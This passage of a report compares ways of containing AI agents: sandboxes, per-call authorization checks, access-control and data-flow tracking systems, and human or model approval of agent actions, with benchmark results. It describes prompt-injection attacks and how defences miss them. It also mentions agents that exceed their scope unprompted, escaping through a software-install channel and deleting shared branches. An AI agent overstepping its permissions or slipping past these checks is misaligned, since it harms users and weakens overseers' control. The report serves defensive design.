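Software outside the model enforces limits such as a closed network connection, which AISI's and Anthropic's tests lacked, so these limits don't depend on what the model believes about its targets. Four kinds of rule work this way, each taking more of the run into account than the last. A sandbox limits which systems an action can reach. A check on each call also examines the call's arguments. Access rules also depend on which agents and tools came earlier in the run. Data tracking follows individual values from their source to destination.

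### Sandboxes

The operating system enforces a sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the one in Codex, explains that the limits also apply to any program Codex starts, such as a package manager or a test runner. The harness therefore doesn't have to work out what a command will do before it runs it. Codex has three common modes:

| Mode | What the sandbox lets Codex do |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Read files |
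| `workspace-write` | Read files, edit those in the workspace and run routine commands there |
| `danger-full-access` | Use any file or network connection, because the sandbox is off |

A setting separate from the sandbox determines when Codex asks for approval. Actions that the sandbox already allows run without review, so in `workspace-write` mode Codex could overwrite a week of someone's work without asking for approval.

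A sandbox also can't distinguish a good use of an open channel from a bad one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email and can leak confidential data in a plausible message. Most agents need at least one open channel to be useful. In OpenAI's July test, the agents got out through the channel they had for installing software.

### Checks on each call

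The harness can inspect each tool call before running it, but common software for building agents checks less than developers may assume. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public source code of two general-purpose products, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. All three limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised.

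LangChain, for example, looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. A correctly formatted bank account number passes, no matter who owns the account. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and relies on the limits of the API key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplied.

Developers can add their own checks, so the audit shows only what happens without them. It also didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may check more. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an independent audit, reached the same conclusion about LangChain/LangGraph.

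Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that allows or refuses each call without using a language model. Suppose the Acme assistant also had a tool for paying suppliers. ScopeGate would check a payment in five stages:

1. **Scope.** The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Restricted values must be on the operator's lists, so money can go only to an account that the company has verified.
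3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a real number between zero and a set limit.
4. **Idempotency.** The harness must supply a key that identifies this payment, which helps to prevent a repeated call from paying twice.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it passes every other stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even if a person prepares the policy long before the run. Otherwise, text that misled the model could also change the rules for checking it.

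In a LangChain simulation, the default settings allowed an unauthorised change of payout account, but ScopeGate blocked the identical call. It also blocked all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared set. An attacking model that received the reasons for earlier refusals made 29 more unauthorised attempts, all of which failed.

These results mostly confirm that the software works as designed, since comparing an account number with a list is easy. ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls in the main control test, but 10 calls are too few to estimate how often it would block useful work. It would block payments to a supplier's genuine new account until somebody added that account to the list.

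Such a check is most useful with cheaper models. In a related test by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 leading models.

### Access rules over agents and tools

ScopeGate checks each call without considering what the agent read earlier. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, a framework that takes this history into account. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which programs cannot change the central policy that governs their access.

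SEAgent records each run as a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow joins two of them when information passes between them. Each tool has fixed labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Two more labels show whether its results are personal and whether they come from a trusted source. Before every tool call, SEAgent searches the graph for paths that match a policy. One policy from the tests amounts to this:

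```
If    a tool returns personal, highly sensitive data
and   information passes from that tool, through any other steps,
      to send_email
then  refuse the email
```

A policy like this can also cover handoffs between agents. If the assistant read the ledger and a subagent wrote the letter, the path would run from the ledger through both agents to the email tool, and the policy would still match it.

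SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, which is the opposite of ScopeGate's default. This makes SEAgent easier to introduce, because operators don't have to list every legitimate action. But if they forget to write a policy for a harmful action, the agent can take it.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks in which one agent misuses another, and worked through a single case.

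A different benchmark, API-Bank, measured usefulness by scoring whether an agent makes the right calls with the right arguments. The tasks were single requests in one setting and conversations the agent had to continue in the other. For the conversations, SEAgent used a memory component that selects which earlier messages the agent receives.

| Tools needed | Single request: unprotected | Single request: SEAgent | Conversation: unprotected | Conversation: SEAgent |
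|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

With single requests, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both after the agent had read Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as untrusted. In conversations, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but correctness fell by 24 percentage points on tasks with two tools. The memory component may have caused that larger drop, since the access rules did little harm with single requests.

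In a further test with several agents, SEAgent raised the success rate from 72.0% to 74.2% on travel tasks and from 52.5% to 63.1% on mortgage tasks. However, the researchers skipped the labels and policy enforcement in this test, so it doesn't show how the rules affect performance.

### Overreach without an attacker

To limit the scope of their work, Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their privileges only in response to adversarial input from outside. This assumption fits benchmarks in which every harmful action begins with an attacker's text.

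Agents can attempt harmful actions even when no outsider prompts them to. No outsider prompted OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agent in Anthropic's log that issued a command to delete branches was responding to its own user.

Whether SEAgent would stop an agent that nobody has attacked depends on the policy. The email policy above doesn't require an attacker, so it would stop a helpful agent as well as a manipulated one. The other three policies in the tests match paths that start at an untrusted source, such as a web page or an unverified agent. The request to clean up branches went from a trusted user to a trusted agent. None of the four policies would match, so SEAgent would allow the deletion. An operator could write a policy about deleting branches, but would have to anticipate the problem. The 0% attack rate is therefore little evidence of how often SEAgent would prevent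 overreach in ordinary work.

### Tracking data from source to destination

SEAgent labels tools, so everything that the ledger returns has the same label. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, label individual values.

CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind and builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the clerk's request, the program that CaMeL runs could be:

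```
emails = search_inbox("Acme")
number = ask_reader("Find the invoice number", emails)
entry  = query_ledger("Acme", number)
letter = ask_reader("Explain the delay to Acme", entry)
send_email(acme_address, letter)
```

1. A planning model receives the clerk's request, but no emails or ledger entries, and writes the program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from outside text, such as the invoice number, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, the reader, which has no tools.
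4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value that draws on other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction in Acme's email can influence only the reader's answer. It might make the reader return the wrong invoice number, but it can't add a payment to the program.

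An agent can follow the correct plan and still do harm if it uses a wrong value. In a test by Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked CaMeL to let in a relative whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL followed the correct plan but granted access to a stranger, because outside text had changed the ID. A policy requiring IDs to come from a trusted source would have blocked the stranger, but it would also have blocked the relative, whose real ID came from a message too.

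FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model continue to choose one call at a time. In the design by Costa and colleagues, when a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the stricter label, and later calls may fail the policy check. FIDES has two main policies:

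- A call with significant consequences must result from a trusted context.
- A call that sends data out may go only to people who are allowed to read that data.

An organisation can use either policy or both. Some tasks need a little information from untrusted text before the agent can choose its next step, so FIDES can have a separate model answer in a restricted form, such as yes/no or a choice from a list. A yes-or-no answer can carry almost no instructions or secret information, so a policy can allow it where it would block free text.

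CaMeL's program exists before the first tool call, which means that software can also check the whole program in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension of CaMeL, called CaMeLoT, that does this with rules about order. For the Acme assistant, one rule could be

**AG**(send_email ⇒ draft_reviewed).

**AG** means "at every point on every path through the program". The rule allows a call to `send_email` only if the program has already called a tool for reviewing the draft.

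CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected a large difference because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. One unsafe plan opened an incident ticket and never closed it. Checks on individual calls can't catch this because the fault is a missing call.

### What protection costs in completed tasks

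A defence that refused every call would stop every attack, so tests of security also have to count completed tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures both security and task completion. It has 97 user tasks and 74 tools in four simulated environments. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks the environment's final state to determine whether the agent did what the user asked and whether the attacker succeeded. If a language model did the scoring, an attack might mislead it too.

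Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared how many tasks FIDES and a basic agent each completed when there were no attacks. The basic agent puts every tool result straight into its context.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
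| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policies.

Policies stopped the attacks on both the basic agent and FIDES, but FIDES completed more tasks under them in every category except travel. The basic agent lost nothing in travel because most travel tools could run in an untrusted context. In banking and Slack, FIDES with policies still completed only about half as many tasks as the basic agent without them.

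The reason is that about 43% of the tasks in those two environments require the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads, compared with only 5% in the office environment. One banking task, for example, asks the agent to pay a bill described in a text file. The user wants the agent to follow the file's instructions, but the software can't distinguish them from an attacker's.

Ji and colleagues don't report how many tasks SEAgent completed on AgentDojo, so its perfect score there may have come with a similar drop in completed tasks. One of its policies refuses most writing actions after the agent has read unfiltered external data, much like the rule that cut the basic agent to 20.0% on Slack.

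Many tasks still fail under CaMeL, even with a newer model. In September 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, without attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks (51%). CaMeL and CaMeLoT both refused the plans for 17 tasks. Another 22 tasks failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model might fix many of those. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% from CaMeL's original paper, but the set-ups differed, so the two results don't show a decline.

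In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss from fixed policies at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it sets a protected agent that gets no human help against an unprotected one that would keep stopping for approval in a real product. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the model which labels and policies apply, so that it can account for them when planning. Without human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES under the same enforcement, so the gain did not require weaker security.

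Fixed plans are harder to use when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write a complete plan before it could see the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. This method kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The researchers left out policies on data because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. What appears on the screen can therefore influence which branch the agent follows.

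Labels also become more restrictive as a run goes on, an effect known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in a simulation without language models. Each simulated agent kept the strictest label it had received, and the study measured the share of tool calls that took place under a strict label. When all messages went through an orchestrator, this share was about 5 percentage points higher than in the ideal arrangement, because the orchestrator picked up labels from everything it passed on. Direct connections between agents avoided this increase.

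Using more agents also helped, but it creates more connections to monitor. Five agents that can all contact one another have 10 connections, while 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the number of restricted calls. No arrangement removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems need a safe way to relax labels.

Existing data tracking also adds too much running time to be practical for agents that have to respond quickly, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

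AgentDojo also has limits. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops a fixed set of attacks but fails against an attack designed to defeat it. This matters more for defences that try to recognise attacks than for CaMeL and FIDES, which don't need to. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and with outside instructions that the agent ought to follow. Systems that distrust all outside instructions will probably do worse on it than on AgentDojo.

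### The letter to Acme under each rule

Suppose again that the ledger entry for invoice 4417 includes the note about Birch's price and the assistant puts that price in its letter to Acme.

| Rule | Would it stop this letter? | What it would have to know | Would it also stop a harmless letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Only if it blocks the mail system | Which systems the assistant may reach | Yes |
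| Check on each call | Probably not | Which recipients and values the company permits | No |
| Access rule | Yes, if a policy covers the path from the ledger to email | That the ledger is confidential and that email leaves the company | Yes, if the assistant has read the ledger |
| Data tracking | Yes, if the note has the right label | Who may read each part of the ledger entry | Only if the letter draws on the note |

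A check on each call would confirm that Acme is a permitted recipient, but it couldn't compare the body of the letter with a list of permitted values, because the body is free text. The check would work if the company restricted the assistant to a few standard letters, but then the assistant couldn't explain an unusual delay.

The access rule blocks too much. The clerk asked the assistant to look up the invoice and write to Acme, but once it has looked up the invoice, it can't write to Acme at all.

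Of the four, only data tracking could stop this letter and still allow a useful one, but it depends on how the ledger labels the note about Birch, which is in Acme's account. If the ledger labelled everything in that account as readable by staff and Acme, CaMeL would send Birch's price without any violation. The note would need its own label, such as "staff only".

With that label, the letter in the program above would fail the policy check, because the reader model wrote it from the whole entry. To get a useful letter, the company could use FIDES's restricted answers, where a separate model reads the note and chooses one reason from a list, such as "missing purchase order" or "price check". The assistant could then tell Acme that the invoice was on hold for a price check. Someone at the company would still have to decide that suppliers may learn these reasons. The AgentDojo tests of FIDES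 didn't include restricted answers, so there is less evidence for them.

Data tracking helps less with the other letter, in which the assistant accepts a price increase because Acme's email asked for confirmation. Acme is allowed to read everything in that letter. A policy could block any letter that draws on Acme's emails, but then the assistant couldn't answer them.

### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

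Supporters of fixed rules value the guarantee these rules can provide. Kolluri and colleagues argue that data tracking eliminates prompt injection by design if the labels and policies are correct. A company can rely on that guarantee without knowing how future attacks will be worded or which model it will use next year.

However, somebody has to write those labels and policies. CaMeL needs a policy for every tool, and Tallam and Miller, who work for a security start-up, expect an organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Ji and colleagues reduced the labour by having a language model propose labels for people to correct. Mellafe Zuvic's condition for ScopeGate, that no part of a policy may come from a model, would rule this out. That condition is safer but may be too expensive for a company with many tools, and careful human correction removes much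 of the risk of using a model's proposals.

A model's judgement can deal with situations that no policy covers. No rule mentioned renewing a software subscription, but a model could recognise that this isn't part of processing invoices, though it may also fail to. AISI relied on its agents' judgement when it didn't tell them to leave real people alone.

Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo to test a defence in which a model selects the tools a task needs and removes the rest before the agent starts. It cut the number of successful attacks from 152 to 20 without any policies. A similar reduction in honest mistakes would be a large improvement, but it is worth less against an attacker, who can send a hundred emails and needs only one to work.

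Fixed rules can also work together with the model's judgement. A company can state some limits exactly, such as which accounts may receive money and which ledger fields may be sent outside the company. Fixed rules suit these limits, especially where nobody could undo the harm from breaking them. The model can then use its judgement within the limits. In Prudentia, for example, the model takes into account policies it can't change when it plans.

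Limits that depend on the task are harder to state in advance. To handle these, CaMeLoT can optionally have a model read the user's request and propose requirements from a fixed set of forms, such as "this call only after that one". Ordinary code rejects malformed proposals and turns the rest into formulas that it can check. The code can enforce only what the model proposes. If the clerk had asked the assistant to show a colleague the letter before sending it and the model missed this, the assistant could send the letter without doing so.

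## Who approves a step that crosses a boundary?

Some steps are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. The harness can pause the agent at such a step and ask for approval. The protection then depends on who answers and how carefully they read the request. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, whose makers publish their approval settings in detail.

### What Codex asks about

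Codex users choose a sandbox mode and, separately, an approval policy for when Codex must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the common combinations:

| Sandbox mode and approval policy | What runs freely | What raises a request |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only`, `on-request` | Reading files | Edits, commands and network access |
| `workspace-write`, `untrusted` | Reading and editing files, and commands that Codex knows only read data | Other commands |
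| `workspace-write`, `on-request` | Reading files, and edits and commands in the workspace | Edits outside the workspace and network access |
| `read-only`, `never` | Reading files | Nothing |
| `danger-full-access`, `never` | Everything | Nothing |

The third row is the usual setting for a project under version control, and OpenAI's products label it "Ask for approval". The workspace is the current folder plus temporary folders, but Codex can't change the project's version history or its own settings folder there. It has to ask before a command loads any web page.

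The last two rows have the same approval policy but different effects. With `never`, Codex shows no prompts and does what it can within the sandbox, so in `read-only` mode it can't edit anything. Full access also removes the sandbox, so a command that fails in the fourth row runs in the fifth.

Codex can also ask for approval before it calls a tool in a connected app, if the tool's description indicates side effects. It always asks if the description marks the tool as destructive. Both checks depend on the tool's author describing it correctly.

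A user who receives a request can approve the action once or, as OpenAI describes its own practice, approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Users can also write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for any command that starts with certain words.

### Claude Code's modes

Claude Code puts similar choices into six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* compares:

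| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Claude Code asks the user |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Claude Code asks the user |
| `plan` | Reading, and exploratory commands that a second model approves | Edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| `auto` | Whatever a second model or the user's rules allow | Claude Code blocks them, and Claude looks for another way or asks |
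| `dontAsk` | Reading and actions that the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | A few actions still need approval |

`dontAsk` and `bypassPermissions` both normally run without interrupting the user. `dontAsk` refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, while `bypassPermissions` runs nearly all of them. Choosing the wrong one for an unattended job would either stall the job or leave the agent with almost no limits.

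Rules that forbid a tool apply in all six modes. If the company forbade `send_email`, the assistant could not email Acme even if the clerk had switched to `bypassPermissions`. An administrator can also require approval for particular tools in any mode.

When an agent runs unattended, no one is there to approve its calls. Claude Code starts such runs in Manual mode by default. In that mode, a call that needs approval fails unless the developer has approved it in advance or supplied software to answer the request.

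### What the approver needs to know

An approver needs to know the exact action, its target, whether anyone can undo it, and which part of the user's request it serves. Without the target, for example, a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches couldn't know that it was about to delete the shared copies.

Missing context can make a request impossible to judge. In a browser game about approving agents' commands, players missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. In one disputed prompt, the agent requested permission to read a settings file where many developers keep secret keys. Players couldn't tell whether this was safe because the prompt didn't show what the file contained.

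For the letter to Acme, a poor request would be:

```
The assistant wants to use send_email to complete your task.

[Allow once]   [Allow for this session]   [Deny]
```

The clerk did ask for a letter, so this looks fine. But the clerk can't see what the letter says, and the second button would also approve letters that the assistant hasn't written yet. A better request would be:

```
Send this email?

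To:          accounts@acme.example (outside the company)
Text:        "Invoice 4417 is on hold because you charge £9.40 a valve
             and Birch charges £8.10. Could you review your price?"
Undo:        Not possible once Acme has received it
You asked:   "Find out why the invoice from Acme is late
             and write to Acme about it."
Draws on:    Acme's emails; ledger entry for invoice 4417,
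             including a finance note about another supplier

[Send once]   [Edit]   [Deny]
```

The harness should copy the recipient and the text from the tool call, because a model's summary could leave out the price. It can also copy the clerk's words and take the "Undo" line from a fixed description of the tool. The "Draws on" line is harder to produce because the harness needs labels on the data. This line helps most when the letter gives Birch's price without naming Birch.

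Even a perfect request doesn't help if it goes to someone who can't approve it. The clerk has no authority to waive the company's rule about other suppliers' prices, so the letter still exceeds the assistant's authority if the clerk clicks "Send once". A company that wanted to allow exceptions would have to send these requests to someone in finance who can grant them.

### How carefully people read requests

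Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands and someone who read every one closely would also approve nearly all of them. To measure carelessness, researchers have to know which requests should have been refused.

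For a study of permission approvals, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew it only as a coding study and worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

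The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how the two sets of answers overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
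| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had checked everything auto mode allowed, they would have caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. A second reviewer who already approves commands by habit adds little.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting a real codebase. The game's players did far better, probably because they were looking for threats, though the game also used different prompts. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. These are reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13.6%, but ordinary users would have to be several times more careful to close the gap.

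People who check an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

### Rules that stop the questions

Many users respond to frequent approval prompts by reducing how many they see. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that "a sizable minority" of Codex users in OpenAI's internal traffic had a rule allowing every command that begins with `python` (*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Python can run almost any program, so that rule approves nearly everything in advance.

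In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect, but it isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

A setting that asks for approval of every command may protect people less than one that asks rarely, if it leads them to turn off approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many requests to add narrow exceptions, such as one extra folder or the exact command that runs their tests. These exceptions remove routine requests without approving unrelated ones.

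### Ten thousand actions in Codex

Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 needed approval and went to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

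OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox's settings. In the snapshot, Codex would have interrupted its users 720 times with manual approval instead of 3, or 240 times as often. This is roughly in line with the factor of 200 that OpenAI reports for its internal use.

The count doesn't show how safe the arrangement was. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied 7, which could mean that it caught every dangerous request or, if 70 were dangerous, that it missed at least 63. The 9,280 unreviewed actions inside the sandbox weren't necessarily harmless either.

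A count also gives every action the same weight, even though one email containing Birch's price could do more damage than the other 9,999 actions together. Judging safety requires cases where the right answer is already known, and OpenAI tested those separately. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user had asked. That result is better evidence of safety than the snapshot, although synthetic cases may be easier or harder than real ones.

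### When a model gives the approval

Models now make many of these decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By late November, it was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In October, GitHub (2026) gave its Copilot agent a similar option, in which a model lets clearly safe requests proceed and the user decides the rest.

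Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents this kind of review as a guarantee. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

The results support the caution. In March, Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in its test set. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. The later study compared auto mode with people who mostly weren't checking carefully, a lower but probably more realistic standard.

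Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users choose their own mode and may do different work in each.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and preferred agents that lack the data and tools to do harm.

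### Approving each step or the whole plan

The alternative to approving each step is to approve a plan or a scope before the work starts. People seem to pay more attention to plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference is unrelated to safety, because a user may reject a plan to get a better design, but even that kind of rejection suggests that the user read the plan.

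Approving a plan is also closer to the decisions users already make. In an analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. A user asked to approve one shell command has to judge a part of the work that they have mostly left to the agent.

Seeing the whole plan can also reveal a dangerous combination of steps. A clerk who sees "read the finance department's notes on invoice 4417, then write to Acme" can spot the possible leak before anything happens. Three separate prompts would each show only one step, which would look harmless on its own.

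However, a plan approved in advance can't include what the agent hasn't found out yet. Until the agent queries the ledger, everyone involved may be unaware that the entry mentions Birch. The clerk could approve "explain the delay to Acme" in good faith, and the letter with Birch's price would fit that description. Approval in advance works well for actions whose effects are clear from the plan, such as reading Acme's account, but poorly for text that hasn't been written yet.

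When Claude Code users approve a plan, they usually choose the next mode with the same click, either auto mode or manual approval of each edit. A user who likes the plan may therefore agree to less supervision without much thought.

Software can enforce a scope more easily than a plan written in ordinary language. For example, OpenAI's own network policy for Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Somebody makes most of these decisions once, with time to think, and only unfamiliar destinations interrupt the work.

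For the Acme task, the company could approve three things in advance: reading Acme's emails, reading its ledger account, and preparing one letter to its usual address. The clerk would then approve only the finished letter, which focuses the clerk's attention on the one step that nobody can undo. Asking for fewer approvals may not be enough by itself, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. The approval request still has to make any problem easy to see.

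dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that some experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. This suits a long coding task, where a user can usually reverse a bad edit, but it suits the letter much less, because the user can't stop an email that has already gone out.

### Where a person still decides

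Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes how three of Anthropic's customers use auto mode, and in each case somebody keeps certain actions for themselves:

| Company | Ordinary work | What a person still approves |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro, which develops self-driving technology | An engineer uses auto mode for all coding, including overnight runs | Reviews of colleagues' code, before the engineer sends them |
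| Gusto, a business software company | A cloud engineer uses auto mode for investigations and log checks | Each tool call that affects live production systems |
| Garner Health, a healthcare technology company | Most of the platform team uses auto mode in every session | Messages to other people, in the platform manager's own set-up |

Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, and the exceptions are mostly individual habits rather than company policy. The exceptions are still informative because they show that even enthusiastic users treat production systems and messages to other people differently. A mistake in either case affects someone other than the user and may be irreversible. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. For the same reasons, a person should approve the letter to Acme.

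Companies are also trying to reduce the time people spend on review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a search for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes the team has to undo. That test makes sense for faulty code, which tends to cause visible trouble. It would work less well for the letter, because Acme has no reason to report that it has learned Birch's price, so the company might cut back its reviews without ever recording an incident.
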